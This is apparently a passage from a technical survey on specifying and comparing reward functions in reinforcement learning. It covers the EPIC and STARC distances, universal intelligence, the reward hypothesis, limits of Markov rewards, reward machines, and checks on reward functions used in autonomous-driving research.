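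### Comparing reward functions without training on them

Different reward functions can rank policies identically, which makes it hard to measure how far a proxy is from the true reward. Subtracting one function from the other doesn't work, because the difference is large between R and 100R, which rank all policies identically, and small between 0.001R and −0.001R, which rank them in opposite orders.

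Developers can instead train a system on the proxy and see what it does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that this is expensive and that a bad result could be the fault of either the reward or the training. A good result can also mislead. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first and puts C above B. The system still goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it will go to C, the user's least favourite.

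Gleave and colleagues therefore introduced a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first removes any potential-based shaping by converting each reward function to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters inside the average stand for randomly drawn states and actions. If a designer raises the potential of s by 1, R(s, a, s′) falls by 1, but so does the average of R(s, A, S′), which the formula subtracts, and the two changes cancel. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two standardised functions over a chosen sample of steps, known as the coverage distribution:

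D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated reward functions, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. If both rewards depend only on the state reached, the distance follows directly from the correlation between the original rewards. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this shortcut to compare a true reward for reaching a goal with the output of CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a description.

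EPIC comes with a guarantee. If a system optimises the proxy perfectly, its regret on the true reward R is at most

16K‖R‖₂D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖₂ is the typical size of the rewards and K measures how badly the coverage distribution under-represents the steps that the best policies take. As D approaches 0, so does the regret. For ordinary values of D, though, the bound can be very loose. With 100 states, four actions and uniform coverage, K can be as high as 40,000. At γ = 0.99 and ‖R‖₂ = 1, the bound is then 64 million times D. If no reward is larger than 1 in size, regret can't exceed 200 anyway, so the bound is uninformative unless D is below about three in a million.

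In practice EPIC did much better than the bound suggests. Gleave and colleagues compared several rewards in a simulated maze, trained systems on each, and measured each system's true return. They then repeated the training in a test maze with the wall moved.

| Reward used for training | EPIC distance, random coverage | EPIC distance, mixed coverage | True return, original maze | True return, test maze |
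|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, a small distance from the true reward was associated with a good return, even in the unfamiliar maze. Gleave and colleagues designed another reward, Mirage, to make the method fail. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. Random exploration rarely reaches that spot, so when distance is measured on random runs, Mirage appears closer to the true reward than any of the learned rewards. Yet a system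 trained on it performs terribly. Mixing random runs with an expert's runs exposes the problem, because the mixture gets past the wall and then wanders. But someone who doesn't know where a reward is wrong can't be sure that the sample includes that place.

STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a later family of distances that also accounts for how the environment responds to actions. Suppose a junction causes a crash one time in ten. One reward function gives 10 for getting through and −50 for a crash, while another gives 4 for entering the junction whatever happens. The two rank all policies identically because their average reward is the same. STARC gives them a distance of 0, but EPIC does not. If the crash rate rose to three in ten, the outcome-based reward would average −8 and the flat reward would still be 4, so the STARC distance would no longer be 0.

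One way to calculate a STARC distance begins with any fixed policy and its value function V. The method replaces each reward with the average of

R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)

over the possible next states. On the path from A to the goal, take the policy that always moves forward. Its values at A and B are 1 and 1 under the original reward, and −4 and −1 under the shaped one. Both versions then give 0 for each step forward and −1 for running out of time at A, so the shaping has disappeared. The method finally rescales both functions to a common size and measures the distance between them.

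STARC distances give a stronger guarantee than EPIC. Suppose a system moves from one policy to another that scores at least as high on the proxy. Skalse and colleagues prove that the most true return it can lose, as a share of the range between the best and worst policies' true returns, lies between two constant multiples of the STARC distance. The worst-case loss is therefore small if and only if the distance is small. EPIC has no such lower bound, and its upper bound depends on the size of the rewards, which can be huge even when the policies' returns barely differ. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, one STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

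Estimates in larger environments are rougher. Skalse and colleagues used a simulated robot arm to compare a true reward with a shaped copy of it. The distance should have been 0 but was estimated at about 0.90, compared with 1.71 for a reward with its sign reversed. The estimates put the test rewards in the expected order, but a developer couldn't have concluded from 0.90 that the copy was faulty.

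STARC's advantage depends on knowing where the system will operate. Gleave and colleagues show that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment, because in some environments actions have no effect and all policies do equally well. Skalse and colleagues don't consider dependence on the environment a meaningful limitation, since sampling from it is enough. That seems fair for a warehouse robot, but a distance that doesn't assume a particular environment may be more useful for a car that will drive in cities its designers have never seen.

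Computing either distance requires a second reward function, and the true one is rarely available outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and trusting larger clusters more. This could help, although methods that learn from the same biased data might well make the same mistake.

### Adding scores across tasks

Suppose one system scores 10 at driving and 0 at chess, while another scores 4 at driving and 1 at chess. The first has the higher total, 10 to 5. If the reward for a chess win were 10 instead of 1, the second would have the higher total, 14 to 10, even though both systems drove and played exactly as before.

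Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, made the most ambitious attempt to add up such scores. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measure it with a weighted sum over every environment that a computer could simulate and that meets a condition on total reward:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^{−K(μ)} V_μ^π

Here μ is an environment, V_μ^π is the expected total reward of agent π in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. This K is unrelated to the K in EPIC's bound. Each environment determines when the agent receives a reward, so it includes its own goal.

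To keep the sum finite, Legg and Hutter require that rewards are never negative and that no environment can give more than 1 in total. They considered discounting instead, but they would have had to choose how far ahead an agent should look, and they wanted a single definition that didn't depend on that choice. For example, one agent might quickly settle for 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds at 0.2 and then gets 1 per round. After 100 rounds the quick learner leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the explorer leads by 936 to 900.

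With the cap, the choice becomes part of how each environment is defined. In one of their examples, an agent receives a reward of 2^{−k} in round k if it does the opposite of what it did in the previous round. An agent that needs ten rounds to discover this can collect only about a thousandth of the total reward. The cap also doesn't create a common unit of reward. An environment that gives half as much reward for the same achievements also satisfies the cap, and would contribute half as much to the sum if its weight were the same.

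Legg and Hutter acknowledge a more philosophical objection, that the universe doesn't give particular agents rewards, let alone capped rewards. They reply that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent, and the cap would be a rule for that system. For simplicity, they treat the goal system as part of the environment.

The weights matter even more than the cap. Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10. This is why Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion but couldn't exploit simple patterns in easier environments, has a very low score. Legg and Hutter rank it below a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

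Their justification is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They argue that an intelligent agent should expect simple explanations to be right more often, so a test should reward this expectation on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the formula. The objection seems right if the purpose is to measure how useful a system is. A task doesn't matter more because a short program describes it, even if short programs are more likely to explain some data.

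Program length also depends on the reference machine that runs the programs. Suppose one agent earns 1 in environment E and 0 in environment F, while another does the reverse. On a machine where E takes 10 bits and F takes 12, E has four times the weight, so the first agent scores higher. If another machine needs 12 bits for E and 10 for F, the second agent scores higher. Changing the machine alters program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, but a ten-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand. Legg and Hutter expect the choice among simple machines to make little difference for highly capable agents, but admit that they have no elegant solution.

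Nobody can calculate the exact score, because no algorithm can find the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that the measure is computable only in the limit, which makes it hard to build a practical test. Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents on a large sample of randomly generated environments and replacing program length with a measure that also counts running time. That would make a test feasible, but someone would still have to choose how much weight each environment gets. A hospital and a games studio could choose different weights and so disagree about which of two systems is better, even if they agreed on how well each system performs every task.

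## Which goals can be written as a reward

The hospital and the games studio can each write down the weights they want. Some goals pose a deeper problem, because no choice of numbers in an ordinary reward gives the right ranking. Sutton's reward hypothesis rules out such goals, because it treats every goal as maximising an expected sum of rewards.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin, Abel and Dabney, makes this claim precise enough to test. The paper defines a goal as a set of preferences between histories, and between gambles over histories, where a history is a record of what an agent observed and did. One policy is better than another if, from some moment onwards, the person with the goal always prefers the gamble it produces. Under the hypothesis, some reward function and discount factor rank all policies in the same order as these preferences do. The discount factor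 may vary from step to step, so the definition covers plain sums, discounted sums and long-run averages.

### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling and colleagues prove that a step-by-step reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already applied the first four to preferences over gambles in general.

Completeness requires that, for every pair of options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Liking an apple and a banana equally is consistent with completeness, but having no idea how to compare them is not.

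Transitivity rules out circular preferences. Suppose three passengers vote on a route. The first ranks the fast road first, the scenic road second and the cheap road third. The second prefers scenic, then cheap, then fast, and the third prefers cheap, then fast, then scenic. Two of the three prefer fast to scenic, two prefer scenic to cheap, and two prefer cheap to fast. These majority preferences form a circle, so no set of scores can match them. Premise 1 can therefore fail for a group even if it holds for every member.

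Independence means that a possibility shared equally by two options shouldn't affect the choice between them. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate, because the chance of chocolate is the same in both.

Continuity requires a break-even point, which for the driving reward is a crash risk of one in six. Someone who wants to arrive but would accept no risk of a crash, however small, has no break-even point and so violates continuity.

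Bowling and colleagues call the fifth condition temporal γ-indifference. It says what may happen when the same step t comes before two different futures, A and B. There must be a number γ between 0 and 1, depending only on t, that makes the person indifferent between two gambles:

- t then A with probability 1/(1 + γ), otherwise B
- t then B with probability 1/(1 + γ), otherwise A

With γ = 1, both gambles are fair coin flips. Suppose a traveller has an even chance of a pleasant journey or a dull one, and has to wait ten minutes before one of them. The condition requires the traveller not to care which journey the wait delays. In terms of utility, it means that

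u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ[u(A) − u(B)]

Under this condition, an earlier step can weaken the preference for one future over another but can never reverse it. A diner who wants curry for dinner after eating pasta for lunch, but pasta for dinner after eating curry for lunch, violates the condition.

If all five conditions hold, each step has a reward r(t), and the utility of a history that begins with t and continues with h is

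u(t then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, 2022) had reached a similar result by assuming that the past never changes how someone ranks possible futures. Their result also gives each step a reward and a multiplier on what follows, but the multiplier can be greater than 1. They needed a stricter condition to get a plain sum of rewards.

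Many people violate independence. In the usual version of a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, they prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each option, so independence requires anyone who prefers the guaranteed $1 million to prefer the 11% chance of $1 million too.

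Bowling and colleagues reply to evidence of human irrationality by separating the goals people express from how they behave when pursuing them. This distinction protects the theorem from that evidence, but it doesn't help a designer who learns people's goals by asking them to make choices. The designer still has to decide whether answers like these are mistakes or show that people value certainty.

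### An agent's goals and a designer's goals

The theorem applies whether the goal belongs to the agent or to a designer. If the agent has goals about its own observations, it can compute the reward from what it has just seen and done. More often, a designer has the goal and sends the agent a reward. The five conditions then apply to the designer's preferences over what the designer observes, which may be much more than the agent observes.

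A reward can reflect something the agent can't observe. For example, a taxi's sensors may not detect that a passenger feels ill, but the passenger can press a button to report it. However, if two drives produce identical sensor readings and only one makes the passenger ill, the taxi can't learn to choose between them, even with a perfect reward.

### When a good action depends on an earlier one

A Markov reward depends only on the current step, like every reward in the driving example. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) covers three kinds of goal: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of trajectories. It gives examples showing that some goals of each kind can't be expressed by any Markov reward.

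One of them has two states with two actions each, and the actions don't affect which state comes next. The acceptable policies are those that take different actions in the two states. This is the diner's goal again, with lunch and dinner as the states and pasta and curry as the actions. Since lunch doesn't change the dinner menu, the value of a policy is a number for its lunch plus a number for its dinner. Suppose pasta is worth 3 at lunch and 2 at dinner, while curry is worth 1 at lunch and 4 at dinner.

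| Lunch | Dinner | Acceptable | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta | Curry | yes | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| Curry | Pasta | yes | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Pasta | Pasta | no | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Curry | Curry | no | 1 + 4 = 5 |

The scores of the two acceptable policies add up to 10, and so do those of the two unacceptable ones. The two sums are equal whatever the four numbers are, because each pair of policies contains both lunches and both dinners. If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, their sum would be higher too, so no Markov reward can express the goal.

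A reward can still make one acceptable policy the best, as this one does for pasta followed by curry. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a reward can do this for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Skalse and Abate consider this too weak a test, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, and the reward then has to rank imperfect ones correctly. A tester comparing two flawed cars also needs a reward that ranks them correctly.

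Relaxing a goal slightly sometimes makes it possible to write it as a reward. Suppose curry twice is the only unacceptable policy. No reward can score the other three policies equally and above it, because equal totals for those three would force the fourth to be equal too. If the acceptable policies may differ in score, a reward of 1 for each plate of pasta is enough, since it gives them 2, 1 and 1 and gives curry twice 0.

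Abel and colleagues also describe a preference between two policies that differ only in a state neither of them ever reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences because the two policies produce identical histories. Excluding them seems reasonable. A safety engineer may care how a car would react to a flood, but only because a flood could happen, and then the histories would differ.

Abel and colleagues tested how common inexpressible goals are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the 200 sets they drew had no matching reward, and the share without one tended to grow as the acceptable policies became less alike. People's actual goals are probably easier to express than random sets, because people usually have a reason for finding certain policies acceptable.

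Abel and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It calculates how often each policy visits each state, which turns every required comparison into a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. The algorithm works only if the designer knows how the environment behaves. A goal can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

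### Giving the reward a memory

A reward that can depend on the whole history needs only the first four conditions. The designer sets the reward for a step t after a history h to the change in utility that the step brings:

r(t; h) = u(h then t) − u(h)

The diner's lunch then earns 0, and dinner earns 1 if it differs from lunch. This can express the diner's goal and every other goal that meets the first four conditions, but in general it requires remembering the full history. Two dishes and 30 meals already give more than a billion possible histories.

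A reward machine stores only the part of the history that affects the reward. It has a few internal states, moves between them when certain events occur, and gives a reward for each move. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) describes a robot that has to visit one office, then another, and then return to its starting point, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. Returning to the starting point earns 10 only if the robot has visited both offices in the right order, so the reward depends on more than the robot's position. The machine's state records which of the three stages the robot has reached.

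The robot can then treat each combination of position and stage as a state, which makes the reward Markov again. Standard learning algorithms work with their usual guarantees. The grid has 165 positions, so three stages make at most 495 combinations, far fewer than the number of possible paths.

An ordinary reward machine relies on hand-made labels that mark when a relevant event has occurred, such as "the robot is in the left office". Krug and Neider replace these labels with formulas that use the robot's coordinates directly. Their algorithm can also learn the machine from experience by revising it whenever it predicts the wrong reward.

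Noisy rewards make this kind of learning harder. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) describes an agent that must find equipment, dig up gold or platinum, and take it to market. If prices fluctuate, an algorithm that assumes fixed rewards may find no reward machine that fits, or build an enormous one that reproduces the noise. A stochastic reward machine instead gives a distribution of rewards for each move, but learning one requires knowing in advance how large the noise can be.

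### Risk and other ways of adding up rewards

Skalse and Abate give the example of choosing between a certain return of 5 and a 50% chance of 11. The gamble has the higher expected return, 5.5 compared with 5. A cautious person might instead compare the expected square root of the return, which is 2.24 for the certain option and 1.66 for the gamble.

This caution is hard to build into the reward for each step. Gaining 5 when the total so far is 0 raises the square root of the total by 2.24, but gaining 5 when the total is 4 raises it by only 1. So the same event would need a different reward depending on what came before. Skalse and Abate prove that if γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank every conceivable trajectory in the same order, their returns can differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant. This rules out the square root and the other standard formulas for risk aversion.

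Designers can still make a car more cautious about crashes by raising the penalty for them, because that changes the value of a particular event. To make a system cautious about its total reward, they can include the running total in the state. A reward can then express goals like the square-root one, but the system has to learn what to do for each combination of situation and total.

Another option is to keep the rewards but replace the sum. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a discounted sum combines each reward with the result for the rest of the trajectory, r + γ × rest. Replacing this with max(r, γ × rest) scores a trajectory by its highest discounted reward, and using a minimum scores it by its lowest reward. The sum can also be replaced with a mean, a variance or the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to compare average returns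 with their variability, if the algorithm tracks a few extra quantities. In a portfolio task, the method reached an average Sharpe ratio of 1.12, against 0.48 for the better of two earlier methods. Results varied widely over five runs, with standard deviations of 0.92 and 0.79 respectively.

A maximum lacks some convenient properties of a sum. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, but this isn't true of a maximum. If two independent rewards are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, the expected maximum is 0.75, while the maximum of the expected rewards is 0.5. An algorithm that confuses the two will learn the wrong thing. Learning with a maximum also needs extra conditions to converge.

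A poorly chosen formula can also fail to produce the intended behavior. Tang and colleagues trained a simulated lunar lander to maximize its discounted return minus the variance of its rewards. Good landings bring large rewards and crashes bring large penalties, both of which raise the variance, so the lander stayed in the air until the mission ended.

### Goals about what could happen

The goal "You should always be able to return to the start" requires that a robot remain able to go back, whether or not it ever does. Skalse and Abate call such goals modal, the philosophical term for facts about what is possible or necessary.

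A modal goal is stated in terms of what is possible, such as never entering a place from which there is no way back. In a building with a known layout, a designer can list every such place and penalise entering it, but the list will be wrong for another building. Skalse and Abate prove that every modal goal can be written as an ordinary reward in any given environment, but that no single reward works in all environments unless the goal doesn't really depend on what is possible.

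They conclude that ordinary rewards can't capture these goals satisfactorily, because reinforcement learning is meant to let a system learn in surroundings its designer hasn't mapped. The failure is less severe than in the diner example, because a suitable reward does exist for each building. This limitation matters most when a system is trained and used in different surroundings. For example, a robot trained to avoid places from which it could quickly get into danger has some margin for error if the simulator underestimated the danger. Specialised algorithms exist for some modal goals, but they have to work out what is possible as well as observe what happens.

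### Several objectives and constraints

A town has one bus, which can serve either the north or the south each day. The district it serves gets 10 units of service that day and the other gets none. The council scores a policy by the average daily service in whichever district gets less over time. Always going north or always going south scores 0, while tossing a coin every morning scores 5.

If each day is a separate run, no single reward can rank the coin toss first. Its expected return is halfway between the returns of the other two policies, so it can't be higher than both. Giving the reward a memory of earlier events that day doesn't help. If the council treats a month as one run, the bus can alternate between the districts, and a reward at the end of the month can reflect the worse-off district's total. A reward with memory can therefore express complicated judgements about each run,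 but not complicated ones about averages over runs.

Skalse and Abate prove that a goal combining several rewards can be written as a single Markov reward only if it is equivalent to a weighted sum of those rewards. A single Markov reward therefore cannot express the goal of maximising the lowest of several rewards, except in trivial cases. It also cannot express a goal that puts safety strictly first and uses speed only to break ties. Skalse and Abate compare their result with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, in which a group's utility has to be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

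Constraints fail for a similar reason. Suppose a taxi company wants the fastest service with an average of no more than 10 crashes per million trips. The motorway saves ten minutes but causes 20 crashes per million trips, while the town road saves no time and causes five. The company prefers the town road because the motorway breaks the limit. Now suppose that half of all trips must use a private road that has no crashes and saves no time. Using the motorway for the other half brings the average to 10 crashes and saves five minutes per trip, so the company now prefers the motorway. Adding the same private road to both options reverses the preference, which violates independence.

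The constraint can be criticised for this, since safe trips on the private road don't make the motorway any safer. Constraints are still useful when a designer knows what crash rate is acceptable but doesn't know how heavily to penalise a crash, and algorithms for such problems exist. The drawback is that the ranking changes abruptly at the limit. If the limit is 10 crashes per million, a service with 9.9 outranks one with 0.1 if it is a second faster, while a service with 10.1 fails however fast it is.

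A vector reward tracks several quantities separately. The diner can count plates of pasta and plates of curry, and accept any policy with at least one of each. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) proves that for any set of policies that don't choose at random, some vector of Markov rewards can pick out that set. Vector rewards can therefore express the goals that Abel and colleagues showed a single reward cannot.

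However, the vector may have to be very long. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) shows that vector rewards can express any goal that gives each policy a score based on the trajectories it produces, but its construction uses a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state. On the robot's grid of 165 positions, with four possible moves, that would be 108,900 rewards, and somebody would also have to write the rule that combines them.

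### The dispute over a single number

Silver and colleagues defended single-number rewards in "Reward is enough", arguing that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk. They regarded methods for several objectives as specialised solutions that usually don't generalise.

*Scalar reward is not enough*, by Vamplew and colleagues, points out that methods for vector rewards also cover single rewards, since a single reward is a vector with one entry, but the reverse isn't true. Vamplew and colleagues also argue that choosing by weighted sum rules out some reasonable compromises. Suppose three taxis score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for punctuality and comfort. If the weights add up to 1, the third taxi's weighted score is always 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5, so no choice of weights selects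 the third taxi.

Whether this matters depends on what the passenger wants. Choosing between the two extreme taxis by coin toss gives an average of (5, 5), which is better than the balanced taxi on both measures, but every ride is either late or uncomfortable. The balanced taxi is better only for a passenger who cares about each individual ride, but a single reward at the end of the ride could express that preference.

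Vamplew and colleagues argue that an agent that sees punctuality and comfort separately can learn about both at once and adapt quickly if the passenger's priorities change. An agent that has seen only their weighted sum lacks the information to do so. This advantage exists even when every goal is a simple weighted sum. They also point out that animals have separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and pain, that operate on different timescales, although evolution selects only for reproduction.

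Silver and colleagues' position is easier to defend if the reward can depend on everything that has happened. Subramani and colleagues show how to choose rewards and a discount factor so that every trajectory has a different return. In principle, a further function can then assign any desired score to each return. But that function may give very different scores to almost identical returns, and writing it is as hard as scoring every trajectory by hand. It also doesn't help express the council's goal for the bus, which concerns averages over runs.

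### Values that people can't compare

Both sides of that dispute assume that people can weigh their objectives against each other. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues question this, drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang. A stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. Similarly, there may be no common measure for happiness and justice, or for a walk on the beach and a breakfast.

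Such a person isn't just indifferent between the walk and the breakfast. If the two had exactly equal value, adding a better cup of coffee would make the breakfast preferable, but many people would still find it hard to say which they preferred. Assigning each option a utility of 5 and adding 0.1 for the coffee implies a preference that the person doesn't have.

A system has to do something, which is a good reason for its designer to choose a number that settles which action it takes, but this doesn't show that the chosen action was better. One alternative is to keep several reward functions and rank one policy above another only when every one of them ranks it higher. This drops completeness, so some pairs of policies stay unranked. The result may be a more accurate measurement than a single score, but it is incomplete as a means of control because training still needs a way to choose between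 policies that the functions rank differently.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* recommends using other ways to express goals alongside rewards. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare several of these ways by what they can express and how easily a computer can work with them. They list constraints, long-run averages and temporal logic as more expressive than Markov rewards and still compatible with dynamic programming. Temporal logic states goals as formulas, such as "eventually reach the charger and never enter the laboratory".

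Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying goals and found none that was easy to optimise and could also express every goal the others could. Reward machines, temporal logic and long-run averages can each express some goals that the other two can't.

Subramani and colleagues also point out that many methods for learning a reward from people assume that a Markov reward exists. If it doesn't, the method may still return one. Suppose the diner rates each day 1 if lunch and dinner differed and 0 if they were the same. If we use least squares to fit these ratings with the sum of a lunch score and a dinner score, all four possible days get 0.5.

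## Checking a reward function against human judgement

Even when a reward function exists that would express a goal exactly, a designer may write down a different one. The true reward function is rarely available for comparison, but people can check the written function's scores against judgements they trust more, such as that a parked car is better than a crashed one.

### Construct validity

Social scientists have long had the same problem with qualities such as intelligence, which no instrument can measure directly. They call such a quality a construct, and construct validity is the extent to which a score measures the intended construct. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) contrasts a person's height with their socioeconomic status. A ruler measures height with a small error, and averaging repeated measurements reduces that error. Socioeconomic status has to be inferred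 from income, education, occupation and other evidence, and measuring someone's income repeatedly won't reveal that they own three houses. Good driving is more like socioeconomic status. Extra test drives would make J more precise, but it would still miss any part of good driving that the reward leaves out.

One example comes from US health care, where hospitals used models to find the patients with the greatest needs and give them extra support. Many of these models predicted future costs instead of needs. Black patients often had less access to care, so they cost less than white patients with similar needs. A model could therefore predict costs perfectly and still select the wrong patients. Only 18% of the patients that one model selected were Black.

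Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of construct validity, all of which apply to a driving reward. Its scores should look plausible, cover everything that matters about driving, and agree with other trusted measures, such as driving examiners' marks. The scores shouldn't mainly reflect something else, such as how empty the roads were. They should help predict facts that aren't part of the reward, such as insurance claims, and fit what people already know, for example that fog makes driving harder. The last aspect is the effect of using the scores. If a taxi company used them to choose routes, its cars might stop serving districts with difficult roads.

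According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the core of construct validity, as psychologists first formulated it in 1955, is that a measure should agree with related measures and diverge from unrelated ones. Validity is a matter of degree and needs evidence, which test designers often don't provide. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced tests for language models and found that only 53% presented evidence that the test measured what it was meant to.

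### Eight checks on driving rewards

Knox and colleagues devised eight checks for reward functions and applied them to the 19 driving papers they surveyed. They examined ten of the papers closely and wrote to their authors to ask for missing details. Failing any of the first five checks indicates a fault in the reward, while failing one of the last three is only a warning.

| Check | Question | Result |
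|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward encourage a way of driving instead of measuring results? | 13 of 19 used shaping |
| Preference order | Does it rank two drives as people would? | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | How high a crash risk does it allow? | All 9 allowed more than a drunk teenager's |
| Loopholes | Does it encourage bad behaviour seen in trained systems? | No catastrophic cases, but one car clung to the centre of the track |
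| Missing attributes | Does it omit something that matters? | All 10 did |
| Redundant attributes | Does it count the same result twice? | No count given |
| Trial and error | Did the designers adjust it until the system behaved well? | All 8 teams that described their process did |
| Incomplete description | Did the paper omit part of the task's definition? | 9 of 10 did |

The preference check compares just two drives: one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and one in which it never leaves its parking space. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information to score both, and seven of those nine reward functions gave a higher score to the drive that ends in a crash.

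A driving reward can favour crashing over staying parked if its penalty for a crash is too small. The reward in the paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator, gives 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 times the damage, which Knox and colleagues list as a number from 0 to 1. A car that wrecks itself halfway along a 200-metre route scores about 100, while a parked car scores 0. Another reward gives up to 5 for each tenth of a second, depending on speed, and subtracts 10 for a collision. At the ideal speed of 5 metres per second, a car gains enough reward to offset the collision penalty in about a fifth of a second.

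The risk check adds a third drive, in which the car arrives safely. It asks what probability of success, p, would make setting off score the same as staying parked:

G(parked) = p × G(arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

With returns of 10, 0 and −50, p is 5/6, so the break-even risk is again one crash in six trips. Knox and colleagues convert this into kilometres per crash to compare it with human driving. The car completes five trips for every one that ends in a crash halfway, which is 55 kilometres per crash on a 10-kilometre route. The safety engineer who allowed only one crash in 10,000 trips would require almost 100,000 kilometres.

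For comparison, Knox and colleagues used police-reported collisions among US drivers. They also made a rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds by multiplying that age group's crash rate by 37. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than this. Even under the strictest, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers would do as well to drive as to stay parked. That reward's collision penalty looks severe, at 500 plus 1,000 times the square of the speed in metres per second, but a penalty means little until one compares it with the other rewards. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

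A designer might keep the crash penalty low because an untrained system crashes often, and a realistic penalty could teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a low penalty and raising it to a realistic level as the driving improves. Either approach would keep the final penalty realistic. They leave it to later research to show that systems can learn well this way.

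Some attributes are difficult to measure even when a designer remembers to include them. For example, a natural way to measure a taxi's progress is by the share of the route it completes. A taxi that always stops halfway then scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting out. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second taxi, because a passenger left halfway may be worse off than one who never set out.

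Combining attributes is also difficult because they have different units. One option is to convert everything into money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which makes a one-in-a-million reduction in someone's risk of death worth $11.60. Designers can then replace an arbitrary crash penalty with a figure that a government already uses for similar decisions, although they still need dollar values for fear and discomfort.

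### Tuning a reward by trial and error

Designers usually write a reward, train a system on it, watch what the system does, and then change the reward. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that 92% of 24 expert practitioners had designed their latest reward this way. The method catches obvious mistakes, but it tests the reward and the learning algorithm together, so a designer may end up with a reward that compensates for the quirks of one algorithm.

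Booth and colleagues investigated this with a small game called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to go without hunger for as many steps as possible. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

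Booth and colleagues tried 5,196 such rewards with different settings of a simple learning algorithm, and a smaller set with several algorithms. The best rewards in one setup were often not the best in another, and the rankings were largely uncorrelated. One reward led to about 232,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes with one algorithm, but only 107 with another. They call a reward overfit if it beats an alternative in the setup where the designer tuned it but loses to that alternative across a wider range of setups. Overfitting also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair, because a reward tuned for one algorithm gives it an advantage.

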